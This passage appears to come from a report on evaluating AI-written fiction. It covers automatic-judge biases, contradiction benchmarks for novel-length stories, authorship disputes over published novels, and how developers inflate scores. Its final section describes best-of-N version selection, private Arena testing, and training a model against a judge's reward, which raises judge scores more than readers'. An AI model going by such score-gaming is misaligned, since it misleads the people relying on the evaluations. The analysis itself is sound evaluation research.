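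Using several judges doesn't remove a bias toward AI prose if they all share it. Tutone and colleagues' judge gave perfect marks to stories by all five models, which suggests a general bias toward machine writing. Such a bias may partly cancel out when AI systems are compared only with each other, but all of it counts against human writers when they are included.

### Labels and order

Automatic judges react to an author's name more strongly than people do. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Haverals and Martin's human readers and thirteen models chose which version fitted the style better. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

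| What the judge was told | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| The true author | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| The wrong author | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models favoured whichever text was labelled as human. To check whether Queneau's fame was responsible, Haverals and Martin also tried "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and "AI-authored" against "Human-authored". The bias was about the same each time.

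Removing the author's name may not hide that a chatbot wrote a story, because its output may begin with a line such as "Here is your story". A tester should remove such lines before the judge sees the text. Giving the judge a few pairs of stories with false author labels then shows how much any remaining clue could bias its verdicts.

The blind result also counts against the idea that judges always prefer AI writing, because these models had no preference without labels. The task may explain the difference, since matching a named style is more specific than being creative, and Queneau is harder to beat than a Reddit user. Some of the models may also have recognised his passages from their training data, in which case the test wasn't fully blind.

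The order in which the judge sees the stories also matters. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide that comes with the software package pairwiseLLM, warns that the wording of a prompt can push a judge towards the first or second sample. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good stories 60% of the time. If the tester always puts the new model's story first, the new model will win 60% of these comparisons instead of 50%.

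Randomizing the order of the stories spreads the judge's position bias evenly between the models, but judging every pair in both orders also shows how large the bias is. If the judge picks whichever story comes first both times, it has contradicted itself, and the tester can count the pair as a tie. If this happens with a third of the pairs, the tester learns very little about the stories in those pairs.

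### Fluent text and originality

A judge's originality score may actually measure how smooth the prose is. Tutone and colleagues tested this using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. It is calculated from the same probabilities as the training loss in the first section, and unexpected words raise it. One would expect original stories to be somewhat less predictable than stale ones.

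They calculated each story's perplexity using the judge model and compared it with the judge's scores. The correlation was negative for all 11 qualities. It was moderate for originality and novelty, so the judge tended to give higher marks for originality to stories whose words it could predict more easily.

People also gave slightly lower ratings to less predictable stories, mainly for effectiveness and elaboration, so machines aren't alone in preferring readable prose. Some of the correlation may also come from the judge's preference for AI stories, if those were more predictable. Neither point makes the originality score a valid measure of originality.

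Asking about originality in a separate prompt, with no mention of style, should reduce the effect of style on the originality score. To check this, the tester can write the same plot in two versions, one in polished prose and one in plain but competent prose. The originality score should hardly change. If the polished version scores two points higher, the judge is still grading the prose. The tester can also remove most of the prose by giving the judge a short outline of each plot, as in the search for borrowed plots.

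A similar test works for coherence. Surge AI describes a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth but later falls out of a chair, and says that casual readers miss such errors. A tester can plant a few of these errors in otherwise sound stories and see whether the judge's coherence marks fall.

### Correcting for lenient judges

Some judges also give higher scores than others to the same work. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this statistically. It tested 83 models on 67 text benchmarks for creativity, covering stories, humour, figurative language and other fields. For the 24 benchmarks that needed an automatic judge, it used Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini. To save money, only two of the three judged each item.

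This makes generosity a real problem, because a story could do well just by drawing the two kinder judges. The correction, called Judge Response Theory, estimates the quality of the work and the habits of the judges together. In simplified form, the probability that a judge gives at least a certain mark is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the quality of the work, b is the judge's severity and a is how closely the judge's marks follow quality. GPT-4.1 mini was lenient, with a typical severity of −0.93, while Gemini's was close to zero. For average work (θ = 0), and with a set to 1, Gemini would give the mark 50% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 72% of the time. Once the software knows this, it treats a high mark from GPT-4.1 mini as weaker evidence of quality.

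The correction changed the distribution of scores more than the order of the models. The corrected ranking of the 83 models correlated at 0.95 with the ranking from a single judge. So leniency alone wasn't distorting that leaderboard much, but the leaderboard could still be wrong. If all three judges overrate the same kind of prose, that bias remains in the corrected scores.

The same worry applies to the study's main finding, that a single factor explains 81.5% of the differences between models across six creative fields. A judge that favors one model's style in every field could produce such a factor. Beaty and colleagues repeated the analysis using only benchmarks scored by formula and again found a single factor, which makes that explanation unlikely.

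AGC-Judge is an open model trained on 48,299 of the corrected ratings. On three benchmarks that weren't in its training data, its scores correlated at 0.83 with those of the larger judges. This makes it useful for saving money, but the correlation measures how well it imitates other models. More relevantly, on a separate set of creative writing, it tracked human ratings about as well as a leading GPT model did, with much less bias towards AI text.

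Correcting for a shared taste requires human judgements. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes a statistical method that models each score from facts about the grader and the text, such as whether the grader is a person, how long the text is and which model wrote it. If an extra 100 words raise a model grader's scores but not human graders' scores, the tester can estimate the size of the length bias.

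### Validating a judge

Before trusting an automatic judge's ranking, a tester should check that the judge agrees with experts on texts from the models being tested. Agreement on Reddit stories isn't enough, because the judge may score AI prose differently, and two leading models probably differ more subtly than a popular and an unpopular Reddit story. For claims about general readers, the tester should use their judgements instead of experts'.

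The tester might have experts compare 200 pairs, each from a different brief, and run the judge on the same pairs. A good judge would agree with an expert about as often as the experts agree with each other. In the style-emulation study, two experts picked the same prompted excerpt about 77% of the time, so a judge that agreed with one expert 75% of the time would be doing well. The tester should also calculate, for every pair of models, how much more often the judge picks each one than the experts do. This check would have caught the judge that had 73% agreement but gave the weaker model a 68% win rate.

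Evaluators can still use a biased judge by subtracting its bias, but its verdicts may add little precision. Suppose that judge compares another 3,000 pairs and again picks A 68% of the time. On the 200 validation pairs it picked A 23 points more often than the experts did, so the corrected win rate is 45%, with a 95% interval of about 6.7 points either way. The experts' 200 verdicts alone would have given an interval of 6.9 points either way, so the 3,000 extra verdicts barely narrow it. If the judge agreed with the experts 90% of the time and its errors favored neither side, the interval would shrink to about 4.7 points either way.

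Validation against expert judgements applies only to the judge model, the prompt and the kind of text that the tester used. A judge that does well on 500-word stories may fail on a novel. The tester also needs new expert judgements whenever the judge model changes or a new model joins the ranking, especially if the developer may have trained the new model against that judge.

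## Testing a whole novel

Most of the texts tested so far were a few hundred words long. A 90,000-word novel is 200 times as long as a 450-word excerpt, and writing a novel takes abilities that no excerpt can show.

Suppose the lighthouse keeper who receives her own obituary is now the heroine of a novel. If the obituary gives her age as 61, she can't be 58 when a doctor asks in chapter 30, and if she burns it in chapter 2, she can't show it to her sister in chapter 20. The boat she neglects in chapter 4 should matter later, perhaps when somebody needs it. She should also change for reasons the reader has seen. For example, in the last chapter she might let in a stranger she would have sent away in the first. The reader also has to want to start chapter 12 after a long day at work.

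Keeping the facts consistent gets harder much faster than the text gets longer. If each page establishes five facts, a two-page excerpt has 10 facts and 45 pairs of facts that could conflict. A 300-page novel has 1,500 facts and more than 1.1 million pairs. The facts in most of those pairs are unrelated, but the writer still has to notice the pairs that are related.

### Do good excerpts predict a good novel?

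There is a reasonable case for testing excerpts. A system that can't write a good page can't write a good book, so excerpts are a quick way to rule out weak systems. If prose is the hard part of writing a novel, excerpts may also show whether a system could write a good one. A system that works from an outline and keeps notes only has to write one chapter at a time, and software can manage the outline and notes.

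In a comment on the New York Times quiz, the writer Ben Mauk objects that readers buy books, not paragraphs. He asks whether AI can write even an ordinary detective novel without human guidance, with clues that lead to the solution and characters whose motives make sense from scene to scene. He also wonders whether readers value clarity and simple rhetorical devices more in an isolated paragraph than in one they read as part of a longer work. If they do, excerpt tests may favour the wrong writer even when they compare only prose quality. Mauk picked the human text four times out of five in the quiz, but he didn't think his choices reflected what he likes to read.

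Mauk is right about the limits of excerpt tests. Good pages are necessary for a good novel but not sufficient, and the style-emulation study says its cost estimate excludes the human work of turning raw output into a cohesive novel. He also suspects that AI can't sustain a narrative for more than a few paragraphs without a person in charge. He admits that he hasn't used the tools enough to know, and newer evidence suggests he is wrong.

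### Counting contradictions

Contradictions are the easiest fault of long fiction to count. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, introduced ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening, an outline, or both a beginning and an end. The benchmark sorts contradictions into 19 types in five categories, illustrated here with invented examples:

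| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | 6 | A three-day voyage starts on Monday and ends on Tuesday |
| Characterisation | 4 | The keeper forgets the brother she mourned in chapter 3 |
| World-building | 3 | Ghosts that can't cross water cross a river |
| Facts and details | 3 | A sailor's grey eyes turn brown |
| Narrative and style | 3 | "I" becomes "she" halfway through a scene |

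An automatic judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, searches each story for suspicious passages, one category at a time. It then compares the passages in pairs, decides which pairs conflict, and records both quotations with a reason. Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the score is a density:

error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

GPT-5 had the lowest error density, 0.113, or one reported error in every 11 stories of about 9,000 words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520 and GPT-4o had 0.711. The weakest model, a small one from 2024, had 3.664. All these models now have successors. Errors of fact and timeline were the most common, and the number of errors rose roughly in proportion to story length.

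The low numbers are partly due to errors the judge missed. Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, and the judge found 550 of them. Two professional web novelists found only 171, but this shows how little people catch when they skim rather than how software compares with careful readers. The novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. If the stories were 8,000 words long, reading them once at 250 words a minute would take 107 hours, which is more than two full days each even if the novelists split the work.

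The judge also treats every contradiction as a mistake. A narrator who gives conflicting accounts of her husband's death may be lying, and the book may depend on the reader noticing.

### Keeping track of 100,000 words

Most models can't write a novel in one go. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) asked models for 10,000 words in a single response. Only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts came within 20% of that length, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

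Their own system, NSTAgent, writes one chapter at a time. The model first produces an outline, which then stays fixed. Before each chapter it receives the outline and a set of notes, called the narrative state, instead of the earlier chapters. The notes have three parts:

- where each character is, and what they want, know and own
- past events that the outline doesn't mention
- promises the story has yet to keep, such as an unexplained clue

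The model can look up earlier chapters, search them and correct mistakes in them. After writing a chapter, it updates the notes and crosses off any promises it has kept. For one story of 110,700 words, the final notes were 18,500 words long.

Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler system that rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. Both systems worked from the same outlines, with 100 prompts for most story lengths and 50 for the longest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the stories, and the table shows how many contradictions it reported per 10,000 words.

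| Target length (words) | DeepSeek, summary | DeepSeek, notes | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With the notes, the density at 100,000 words was only slightly higher than at 10,000. The summaries did worse because details changed when the model rewrote the summaries. In one story, a doctor says she was born in 1961, the summary later gives "approximately 1963", and near the end of the book her birth date is 6 February 1963. Notes can also preserve mistakes. When a chapter accidentally renamed Bishop Armitage as Bishop Haldane, the model copied the new name into its notes and never used the old one again.

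These densities are far higher than those Li and colleagues reported, although the models are newer. DOME, an older story-writing system tested in both studies, had 1.0 error per 10,000 words in Li and colleagues' study and, counted the same way, 6.9 or 9.6 in the other, depending on the model it ran on. The judge and its instructions probably explain much of the difference, since changing the instructions alone nearly tripled the number of errors reported in one of Wan and Chen's trials. Densities from different studies therefore can't be compared, and a tester who wants to know whether 7.2 is high has to run the same judge on human novels.

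Counting errors over a whole book is also misleading. In an early trial, stories grew from 20,000 to 100,000 words, but the number of contradictions the judge reported rose only from 3.7 to 9.3. Reported contradictions per word had halved, apparently because the judge couldn't list everything wrong with such a long text. Wan and Chen therefore had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that surfaced in roughly the last 10,000 words. When they planted 120 blatant contradictions, some with 100,000 words between the conflicting passages, the judge reported all of them.

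The judge also overcounted errors. When the researchers planted 24 pairs of statements that didn't conflict, it wrongly reported a contradiction of the relevant type in a quarter of them. It often counted a single real error under several types. A density of 7.2 would mean about 65 reports in a 90,000-word novel, but probably far fewer separate mistakes.

Checking only the end of a book also leaves most of it unexamined. Li and colleagues found that contradictions tended to appear around the middle of the stories they studied. If the same is true of novels, the last tenth will have fewer contradictions than the rest. A tester can move the 10,000-word window through the whole book, which takes nine checks for a 90,000-word novel, and have a person confirm each reported error.

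NSTAgent shows that software can write a complete novel-length story from a prompt for about $1.32, with no human help between chapters, but not that the story is worth reading. The judge gave the 100,000-word stories 9.2 out of 10 for writing quality, but Wan and Chen didn't have human readers evaluate them, and they acknowledge that their conclusions are about the metrics, not the experience of reading.

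### Plot holes

A plot can have a hole even when no two statements in it conflict. If a lighthouse keeper spends ten chapters cut off from the mainland and then switches on a radio that worked all along, readers will ask why she didn't call for help sooner.

In *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), Kabir Ahuja, Melanie Sclar and Yulia Tsvetkov inserted plot holes into human-written stories to build a test called FlawedFictions. The leading models of the time had trouble detecting the holes and did worse on longer stories. The researchers also used a model to look for plot holes in summaries and new stories that other models had written from human stories. It reported plot holes over 50% more often in the summaries than in the originals, and more than twice as often in the new stories.

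The detector was unreliable, so these figures are better evidence of a difference than of the true number of plot holes. The result for summaries matters to anyone who wants to judge a novel without reading it. A summary can hide a plot hole by leaving out the radio, or create one by leaving out the explanation for the silence.

### What the readers of 600 novels cared about

For *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025, with 340,000 reader reviews from Goodreads. The novels averaged 121,000 tokens, or roughly 90,000 words. Yang and Jin derived eight criteria from the reviews: plot, characters, writing, world-building, themes, emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book met the reader's expectations.

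The researchers had language models score 150 of the books on each criterion and checked how well the scores matched the books' average ratings. They found that plot and characters mattered most among the qualities of the text, while writing and world-building mattered least. All three criteria about the reader's response were also important.

This is weaker evidence about readers than it seems, because the scores for each criterion came from models. If a model can't recognise good prose, its writing scores won't predict ratings, even if readers care a lot about prose. Results from Yang and Jin's own model, NovelCritique, support this explanation. They had trained it on reviews of the other 450 books, and its writing scores had a correlation of 0.24 with readers' ratings, close to the 0.27 for plot and for characters.

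The study also compared ways of judging a long book. The table shows the Kendall rank correlation between GPT-4o's overall scores and readers' ratings for each method. The last column converts each correlation to the percentage of book pairs that GPT-4o put in the same order as readers, ignoring ties. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole book at once (shorter books only) | 0.06 | 53% |
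| Revise the verdict after each chapter | 0.11 | 55% |
| Judge a summary with short excerpts | 0.13 | 57% |
| Judge each chapter and average the scores | 0.15 | 58% |

With 150 books, chance can move such a correlation by about 0.11 either way, so GPT-4o's results don't establish how the methods rank. Results from the other five models add a little evidence. For all six, judging chapters separately and judging a summary both did better than revising a verdict, though the first two methods differed little. Judging a summary is cheaper because the tester can reuse the summary for many judgements. Yang and Jin also found that a much cheaper model could write the summaries without a clear loss of accuracy.

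None of these methods is good enough to replace readers. NovelCritique did best, with a correlation of 0.28, but it still put about 36% of pairs in the wrong order. Leading models have improved a lot since GPT-4o and may do better. A tester would have to show this on new books, because later models may have trained on reviews of the books used here.

Averaging chapter scores can miss repetition across chapters, which is a particular problem for AI novels. Forty chapters that each deserve 8 out of 10 will average 8 even if they all end with the main character staring out to sea. The judge sees a summary of the earlier chapters but isn't required to lower later scores for repetition.

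### Consistent and dull

A novel can be free of contradictions and still be terrible, for example because it repeats much the same scene for 90,000 words. Good novels also contain mistakes, which readers often forgive. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Sherlock Holmes novel and in his leg in the next.

A developer who trained a model to lower its error density could do so by making the model vague. A story that never mentions a date can't get one wrong. ConStory-Bench's second score, which it uses to rank stories written to the same prompt, could also reward padding:

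score = words / (1 + errors)

An error-free story of 10,000 words scores twice as high as an error-free story of 5,000, even if the second half of the longer one is filler.

Error density is still useful as a warning. Twenty confirmed contradictions in a detective novel are a serious fault, because the reader is supposed to keep track of the facts. But a low count doesn't make up for a reader giving up in chapter 6, so the tester should report error density separately from the readers' verdicts.

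### A procedure for full novels

The tester first decides how much help people may give, since this determines what a good result would show.

| Permitted help | What a good novel would show |
|---|---|
| A brief of up to 100 words | The system can write a novel by itself |
| Choosing the best of five finished drafts | The system sometimes writes a good novel, and a person can recognise it |
| Correcting errors without adding scenes | The system can produce a draft that an editor can finish |
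| Approving the outline and requesting changes | A person and the system can write a novel together |

General instructions, such as NSTAgent's rules for keeping notes, count as part of the system if they stay the same for every book. A plot template doesn't count, because whoever wrote it has already invented some of the story.

The tester then runs the system and logs every prompt, response, discarded draft and human edit, along with the model's version and settings. Software can compare the raw output with the final text and report what share of the words people changed. It should also list the changes, because an edit as small as replacing "drowned" with "swam ashore" could change the plot of the second half of the book.

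Before anyone spends six hours reading a novel, the tester can run the quicker checks for copied wording, contradictions and borrowed plots. Plots are easier to check in novels than in short stories because there are more events to compare. The tester can also ask readers afterwards which book the novel reminded them of. A novel that fails a check should stay in the results as a failure.

The readers should be people who enjoy the genre. They need novels written by humans for comparison, preferably little-known ones they won't recognise, in the same plain format and without the authors' names. One group reads from the beginning, and software records where each person stops.

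How the tester pays these readers affects when they stop. If they earn money only by finishing, nearly everybody will finish or pretend to. It is better to pay by the hour and let readers switch to another book whenever they like. Someone who switches in chapter 9 has shown that they would rather read something else. A few questions about the plot can catch anyone who turned the pages without reading them.

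Suppose 100 people start a novel, 90 reach chapter 5, 40 reach chapter 20 and 35 finish. The opening works, but the middle drives readers away. An average rating from the 35 who finished would hide this, because the people who disliked the book most had already left. The tester should report the share of readers who finished along with the average rating.

A second group reads only three sample chapters from each book, with short summaries of what happens between them. If their ratings predict which books the first group finishes, excerpts are good evidence about whole novels, and later tests can require much less reading. Ten books are too few to settle this, because a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

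### The cost of reading

A 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute. Ten readers for each of ten books would need 600 hours if everyone finishes. Assuming readers are paid $20 an hour, that costs $12,000, while NSTAgent could write ten books of that length for less than $15. Adding ten human novels for comparison would take another 600 hours of reading.

Even 600 hours of reading gives an imprecise estimate. If readers of the same book agree as much as in the earlier worked example (a correlation of 0.15), the 100 readings provide about as much information as 43 independent ones. If half the readers finish, the 95% interval for the finishing rate runs from about 35% to 65%. Fifty books with two readers each would take the same 600 hours and narrow the interval to about 40% to 60%. This design is better for estimating how good the system's novels usually are, but two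 readers are too few to show where people tend to stop reading a particular book.

### Sales, prizes and contracts

It would be much cheaper to rely on the judgments that buyers, prize juries and publishers already make about novels. They also have something at stake. But their decisions are evidence about an AI's ability only if we know what the AI wrote.

Sales mostly measure how attractive a book looks to people who haven't read it. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Coral Hart, a romance author with 21 pen names, says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025. Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026) reports that she found Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month. Her income therefore depends partly on speed, and a fast enough writer can earn a living from books that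 nobody finishes. Without a record of her prompts and edits, we also can't tell from sales how much of each novel is her own work. Mauk assumes that authors like her direct the software through a series of prompts and corrections, as they might direct a ghostwriter.

Bestseller lists have the same problem. The Week's *When bots write books* says that human authors still dominate the charts, but a chart shows the name on the cover, and Hart advises authors not to disclose their use of AI. Amazon probably has better evidence. Its subscription service, Kindle Unlimited, pays authors by the number of pages read, so the company could work out where readers stop reading.

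A prize may be stronger evidence because its jury compares whole books. In October 2026, Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, over separate allegations of AI use and plagiarism. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026) reports that Orélien has stopped compiling evidence that he wrote the book without AI. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed use of generative AI.

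That novel's place in the contest is impressive evidence of what AI can do if a model wrote most of the book, but it mainly reflects Orélien's ability if the model only polished some sentences. The plagiarism claims also raise doubt, since a jury might be admiring something that came from another book. Prizes go to only a few of many books, so even an undisputed AI winner would show only that a system had succeeded once.

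Publishing contracts involve experienced readers with money to lose. Jerry Falade, a doctoral student in Texas, had a two-book deal with Minotaur Books for his first crime novel. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) reports that the deal followed a fourteen-way auction. Falade lost it after an editor accused him of using AI to write parts of the book, according to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). His agents withdrew the manuscript in July 2026, saying they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI. Falade denies using AI and says he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages.

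If a model had written the book, the auction would be remarkable evidence for AI fiction, because publishers competed for it, apparently without knowing its origin. But the authorship is unsettled, so the auction is evidence for neither side. Even if the authorship were settled, a bid reflects what a publisher expects to sell, and this one also covered a second book.

Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* shows what can happen when editing isn't recorded. She published it herself in February 2025, and Hachette released it in Britain that November, where it sold almost 2,000 copies, as Glynn reports in *Publisher cancels horror novel's release over AI claims*. In March 2026, Hachette cancelled the American edition and withdrew the British one. Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026) says this came shortly after the New York Times approached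 the publisher with evidence of AI use.

The detection company Pangram attributed about 78% of the text to AI, according to the Chinese site iFeng, citing WIRED. Ballard denies writing with AI and says that an editor used it on the self-published version. If she is right, she may have invented the plot and characters while a model supplied much of the wording, and the contract and sales are little evidence of whether AI can invent a story. A detector can't show who invented the story, because it examines the wording of the published text and not the drafts. The opposite error occurs when a human editor repairs an AI draft without disclosing it and the model gets the credit.

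Several companies now sell software that records how an author writes, but Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out that someone could copy out a chatbot's text by hand while the software is recording. This makes it very hard to prove that a person wrote a novel without AI. It is easier to prove that an AI system wrote one without human help, because testers can run the system themselves and publish the log. A sceptic can also give the same system a new brief and see what kind of novel it writes.

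## Keeping developers from training to the test

A complete log records how a system wrote its stories, but not how the developer prepared the system. A developer who knows a test well can raise a model's score without making the model a much better writer, and nothing in the log will reveal it.

### Four routes to an inflated score

The most direct way for a developer to train to the test is to commission good stories for every published brief and fine-tune a model on them. A developer can also train on the briefs by accident, if they end up in the model's training data.

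A company can raise its score on a public fiction test without extra training by choosing the version of its model that scores best. Near the end of development, it usually has several candidate versions. If it tests them all and releases the one with the highest score, that version may write slightly better than the others, but luck probably also raised its score.

A developer can also train a model with a judge like the test's own, without using any of the test's briefs. If the test's judge is Claude Sonnet 4, the developer can have the same model, or one with similar preferences, score practice stories, and then train the new model to write more like the highest-scoring ones.

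The last route is for a developer to enter several versions privately on a leaderboard and report only the best result. The leaderboard's own voters or judges then choose which version the developer reports.

None of these is always cheating. Training that pleases a judge may also improve the stories, and every company has to release some version.

### The best of 25

Suppose a developer enters 25 versions that are all equally good, so that every difference between their scores is luck. If the scores follow a bell curve around the true level μ with standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores is on average

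μ + c × σ, where c = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᴺ⁻¹ dx

φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. For 25 versions, c is about 1.97. If the noise (σ) is 10 rating points, the best version will seem about 20 points better than it is.

| Versions tested | c | Average inflation if the noise is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 20 |
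| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A 20-point lead on the Elo scale raises the expected win rate from 50% to 53%. That is a small difference, but it can move a system up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

The same thing can happen with human readers. In a test with 60 briefs and 15 readers per brief, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.9 percentage points, allowing for the design effect of 3.1 from the worked example. A developer with 25 versions that would each win 48% of comparisons in the long run could expect the best result to be about 54%. This assumes that each version gets new briefs. If all the versions face the same human stories, a weak set of stories raises all 25 scores together, so the scores differ less by chance and the developer gains less by picking the best one.

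### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the website type any request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena is a general test, but a fiction leaderboard that accepts private entries would have the same problem.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test several versions under code names and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

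The researchers also tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that a gap of this size is ordinary statistical error, which is true, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can benefit from that error by entering the same model twice and keeping the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of a little over two standard errors, so that difference was probably at least partly real.

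How much private testing helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that these figures depend on a spread the researchers chose, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

Arena's figure is plausible for luck alone. With n votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error of an Elo rating is roughly 347/√n, or about 6 points for 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would gain about 14 points from that noise. But the versions a company tests aren't equally good. For picking the highest scorer of 20 versions to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, and outsiders don't know how much the real versions differ.

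Fresh votes correct for luck, as Arena points out. If a winner's first 1,200 votes overrate it by 20 points and 2,000 new votes arrive after its release, the combined rating is only about 7.5 points too high. Dropping the first 1,200 votes removes the error. But fresh votes don't lower the rating of a model that really is better at winning votes. Arena considers this good, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. However, the model that is best at winning votes between two quick answers may not be the best at writing a story.

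Private entries also show developers what people ask, because a company that runs its model on its own servers sees every request the model gets. When Singh and colleagues increased their entries from one variant to three, the share of Arena's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Such data can be useful for training. The team fine-tuned models on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 items with an automatic judge. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that this isn't evidence about its own leaderboard, where people vote. The result is more relevant to fiction leaderboards, several of which also use a fixed list of briefs and an automatic judge.

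Neither side is neutral. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

Arena has since changed its rules, but it hasn't adopted the researchers' main proposals, which were to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time. In its reply, it promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it would label scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) drops the ten-model threshold, so any model with votes from before its release stays "preliminary" until it has enough new ones. Developers can still test several variants, with no stated cap, and get the results privately. A company that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will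 get the identical model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records no change to private testing between late April and 26 October 2026.

### Training a model to please a judge

Rewarding a story model with an automatic judge is now cheap, and researchers have published the method. The model writes several stories for one brief and the judge scores each of them. Each story then gets an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

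where rᵢ is its score and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's scores. If five stories score 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, the best has an advantage of 1.41 and the worst −1.41. Training makes the words of above-average stories more probable and the words of below-average ones less probable. The model picks up whatever the high-scoring stories have in common, including features that readers don't care about.

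*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, this way. The researchers took 1,388 published short stories and had a language model write a brief for each. Qwen wrote five stories per brief, and Gemini 3 Flash scored them against a detailed rubric. They added the original human story to each group as an example of good work. Computing and judging cost just under $500 in total.

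Gemini 3 Flash ranked the trained model third of 14 on EQ-Bench's creative-writing briefs, ahead of much larger models. But Gemini 3 Flash had also supplied the training reward, so the model had been trained to score well with that judge. When GPT-5.4 scored stories for the same benchmark with a rubric, the trained model came seventh, though less than a point behind fifth place.

Two people also rated stories without knowing which model wrote them. The table compares their verdicts with win rates calculated with the Elo formula from Gemini 3 Flash's ratings on another set of briefs.

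| Opponent | Win rate implied by Gemini 3 Flash | Win rate with human raters | 95% interval for human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training | 87% | 67.5% | 55–80% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, three times larger | 68% | 51.2% | 41–61% |

The human raters found a real improvement, but it was smaller than in the judge's figures, and they found no clear lead over the larger model. The comparison is rough because the human raters and the judge worked from different briefs, some of the texts people rated weren't fiction, and counting ties as half a win pulled the human figures towards 50%. Still, both of the judge's figures lie outside the human intervals.

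Rajendhran and colleagues argue that self-preference can't explain the leaderboard result, because the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, ranked its own stories below the trained model's. This rules out a simple preference for its own writing, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts could write stories that suit the judge's preferences better than the judge's own stories do.

The human raters liked the ambition and voice of the model's writing but found the language heavy, full of jargon and sometimes incoherent, which suggests that the model had learned these faults in training. The researchers had already noticed that training towards the rubric's positive qualities produced overwrought prose, and had added a penalty for it. They also found that short stories could score too well because the judge had fewer sentences to criticise, so they changed the reward to take length into account. Both fixes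 depended on somebody noticing the problem, so this approach can't correct faults that nobody has noticed.

The judge's scores rise more than readers' ratings because the two are imperfectly correlated. Suppose both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ. Someone who generates 25 stories and keeps the one the judge scores highest gains about 1.97 standard deviations on the judge's scale but only ρ × 1.97 on the readers'. With a correlation of 0.5, the gain on the readers' scale is half as large. With 0.23, roughly what Tutone and colleagues found for creativity in human stories, it is less than a quarter as large. Training may widen the gap further, because it can push a model towards kinds of story on which nobody has checked the judge.

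Better judges would narrow the gap. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 1,133 sets of four stories and asked them to find the preferred one in each. Other language models had proposed most of the preferred stories, and people had checked the choices. The best existing judge, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Existing judges also tended to favour AI stories over human ones, so training a model to score well with them could move it away from human writing. A judge the team trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories was right 75% of the time.

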